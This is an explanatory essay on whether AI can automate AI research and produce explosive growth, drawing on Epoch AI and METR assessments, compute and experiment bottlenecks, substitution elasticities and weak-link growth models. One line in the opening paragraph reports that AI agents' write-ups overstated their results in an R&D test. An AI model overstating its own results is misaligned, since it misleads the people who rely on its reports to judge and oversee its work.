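AI already writes much of the code that AI research requires, but inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could choose their own approach and ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. The test covers only one invention, and the 15% can't be used as a value of f_S because it is a share of a performance gain. Still, the results suggest that software research was far from fully automatic in October 2026.

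AI can speed up research without doing all of it. The evaluation organisation METR studied this at Anthropic, with access to internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

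Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's single doubling, in late 2025, may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

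OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how badly they predict text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A strengthening feedback loop could produce a change of that size, but so could other causes. The forum commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the loss should return to a slower decline once that backlog of research is used up, whereas a feedback loop would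 keep it falling quickly.

Even if AI did cause the speed-up, doubling the pace of research is not yet explosive growth. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Tom Davidson, who worked on the explosion condition, is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. More AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computation for experiments, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage. He still thinks one could plausibly slow research later, as the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of chips available for their experiments.

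## What limits the gain from running more copies?

Copies of a model need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. They may also repeat each other's work, and no number of them can finish a job if part of it needs a person.

### Chips to run on

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so it doubles roughly every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chips set off a surge. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

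Human research effort takes about 16 years to double, so chips would still let the number of AI researchers grow very quickly. But chip sales are not growing explosively, since they are growing more slowly now than in 2023.

Demand for AI chips is growing faster than supply. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Chip production could not keep up, so OpenAI would soon have to take chips from customers and training runs, or its researchers' use would have to slow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports the same imbalance across the market. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that the best models will become more expensive to use and that everyday users will switch to smaller ones.

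The usual reply is that each chip can do more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips explain much of that difference, but better software helps too. Evidence cited by Trammell and Korinek suggests that the computation needed for a given capability halves each year. At that rate, 2.6 times the computing capacity could run 5.2 times as many copies after a year. If chip production stopped growing, the number of copies could grow only as fast as software improved.

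### Copies that repeat each other's work

Researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this duplication with λ, the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of copies multiplies research output by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. At that value, doubling output takes four times as many copies, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many.

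The historical estimates already reflect some duplication. In the semi-endogenous model, ideas grow at the rate λn/β, so economists can estimate only the ratio β/λ from data on research effort and growth. That ratio is about 3.1 for the US economy. Explosive growth requires k, the response of research effort to new ideas, to exceed this ratio. If λ is lower than economists assume, β must be proportionally lower too, so the threshold for k stays the same.

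The threshold rises if copies duplicate each other's work more than people do. Suppose λ is 0.75 for human researchers, which implies a β of about 2.3. If λ is 0.5 for copies, k has to exceed 4.65 instead of 3.1. A lower λ for copies is plausible because human researchers have different teachers and different hunches, while copies of one model share the same weights and may all try the same approach first.

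A developer can reduce overlap between copies by giving them different problems. OpenAI did this in its mathematics release, so there was little work to duplicate. We can't infer from this how much work thousands of copies would duplicate if they all looked for a better way to train the next model. Coey (2026) suggests in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI could even raise λ by helping scientists choose which hypotheses to pursue, but so far he has only anecdotes to support this.

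### Computation for experiments

Human and AI researchers who work on AI both have to train models to find out whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats computation for experiments as a separate input from the computation that runs the AI researchers. Running more copies of a model adds researchers, but it doesn't increase the computation available for their experiments.

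The gain from adding researchers without adding compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and experimental compute start out equally important, and a developer multiplies its researchers by 100 while keeping compute fixed. In the standard formula, research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it rises slightly less than twofold, and no number of extra researchers could raise it further than that twofold limit.

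Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a developer with a fixed stock of chips and an AI that can fully replace its researchers. If σ is above 1, software progress becomes explosive when λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, it becomes explosive only when β is negative. They consider this implausible, because with a negative β even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion.

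To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They then measured how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw computation, on the grounds that researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

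The results differ because computation became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of computation falls to a tenth while the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If we use the price of computation, which fell, this implies that they were replacing researchers with compute, but if we use the price of experiments, which rose, it implies that they were paying more because researchers could not replace experiments.

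Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant at every company, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but controlling for the size of the largest models changed it from 2.58 to −0.10, which should not have happened if the estimate were correct.

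Smaller experiments could relieve the shortage. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. A one-off gain doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI that kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests could. More efficient training methods don't help in the same way, because they make the experiments and the full-size training run more efficient by the same proportion.

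If AI labour caused the recent doubling in the pace of AI research, the elasticity σ cannot be zero. A σ of 0.5 fits much better, since a developer could then get close to a doubling before reaching the ceiling.

### Weak links

The rest of the economy may have similar limits. In Michael Kremer's O-ring model of economic development, the failure of one step can ruin the value of all the others. Part of the inspiration was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, became brittle in the cold. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to computers. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

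*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how much weak links have mattered. In its model, output requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. A firm automates a task when people and machines cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

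Over the same period, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81%. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if that share had stayed at its 1950 level, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) would have been lost. The weak links would have limited the gains from better machines confined to the old tasks.

Jones and Tonetti got the shares by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

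Computers' share of income is simpler evidence for weak links. In US private business, it peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

### What would unlimited software be worth?

Suppose AI could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, GDP is multiplied by

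(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and unlimited software raises GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. The Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2.

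| What becomes unlimited | Share of the economy | GDP gain, σ = 0.2 | GDP gain, σ = 0.5 | GDP gain, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | 50% | 19% | 100% | 700% |

The gain from software is small for any σ in the table, but the gain from cognitive labour depends almost entirely on σ. Jones and Tonetti base their low values of σ on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which describe machines that could each do only a few things.

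The 2% figure covers only the work that software does today and assumes that nothing else changes. It leaves out AI that takes over other jobs or speeds up research.

### Simulated paths

Jones and Tonetti include research in their simulations, so automation produces more ideas, those ideas improve the machines, and better machines lead to more automation. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to the estimate for the US economy.

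In the first simulation, automation continues as it has since 1950. Growth accelerates, but in the March 2026 version it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. The corresponding figure was 19% in the January version, by Jones and Tonetti, and 15% in slides Jones presented in May. Whether machines can eventually do everything makes almost no difference for the first 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, but if people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

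The second simulation assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March version, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. In a later version, growth reaches 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Weak links delay explosive growth by decades in this simulation but do not prevent it.

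### Can fast automation overcome the weak links?

Coey objects that little in this model is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. Jones himself notes in his slides that weak links earn high returns, which supports this objection. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than the rest of the economy improves. Coey would add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, because the slow growth of human labour is the main drag on growth in the model. He concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

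Digital workers would help only with tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of progress: getting more work out of each chip, and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an existing model provides more work but doesn't reduce that share. Developers need a more capable model or a better robot to automate the remaining tasks that limit output.

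Bayesian Investor and Jones disagree about the speed of that second kind of progress. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy rather than human labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise find that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it is fast enough.

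Let x be the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows by roughly x/(1−σ) a year, because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3 and x at its historical 1.7%, growth is 2.4% a year. Growth of 30% would require an x of 21%. At that pace, the 19% of tasks that people still did in 2023 would shrink to about 2% within ten years. Automation has never been that fast, but a general-purpose model, unlike earlier machines, does not have to be designed for one task at a time.

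*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which growth explodes once capital can accumulate, even though the share of tasks done by people falls ever more slowly. Wages stagnate in the meantime.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that economists disagree less about how quickly AI will improve than about what it would do to the economy. Weak links are therefore a more important source of disagreement among experts than Bayesian Investor's account of his own dispute with Jones suggests.

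### What has happened so far

Software development is a good place to look for weak links because AI has automated so much of the coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Weak links can explain this gap. If σ is 0.5 and coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, then 2.8 times as much coding yields 1.3 times as many releases. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. Another possible reason for the gap is that some of the extra code is worth less. People were still supervising the tools in the study, so the gap could narrow as AI takes over reviewing and testing.

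Growth in the wider economy has not clearly accelerated. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This counts against Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation as a description of the present, because growth in that simulation starts above 4%. The dispute about the future remains open, because most people who expect explosive growth expect it to follow much more automation than has happened so far.

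Romer was sceptical about AI in *AI Hype and Skepticism*, an interview with MIT Sloan Management Review from about 2024. He expected people to stay in the loop "just to get the job done", rather than for ethical reasons or to supervise. He said the biggest misconception about AI was that it can write software, which he thought was "claiming way too much". He also called autonomous vehicles a bust, and argued that people extrapolate from rapid early progress and don't anticipate how hard the last rare cases will be.

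He was wrong about code, since AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies. Jones notes in his slides that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. The prediction about people in the loop has held up better, given how little of the extra code has led to more releases. He was too pessimistic about vehicles, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but learning to handle the rare cases did take a long time. Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of a slow transition, because driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, more than 20 years ago.
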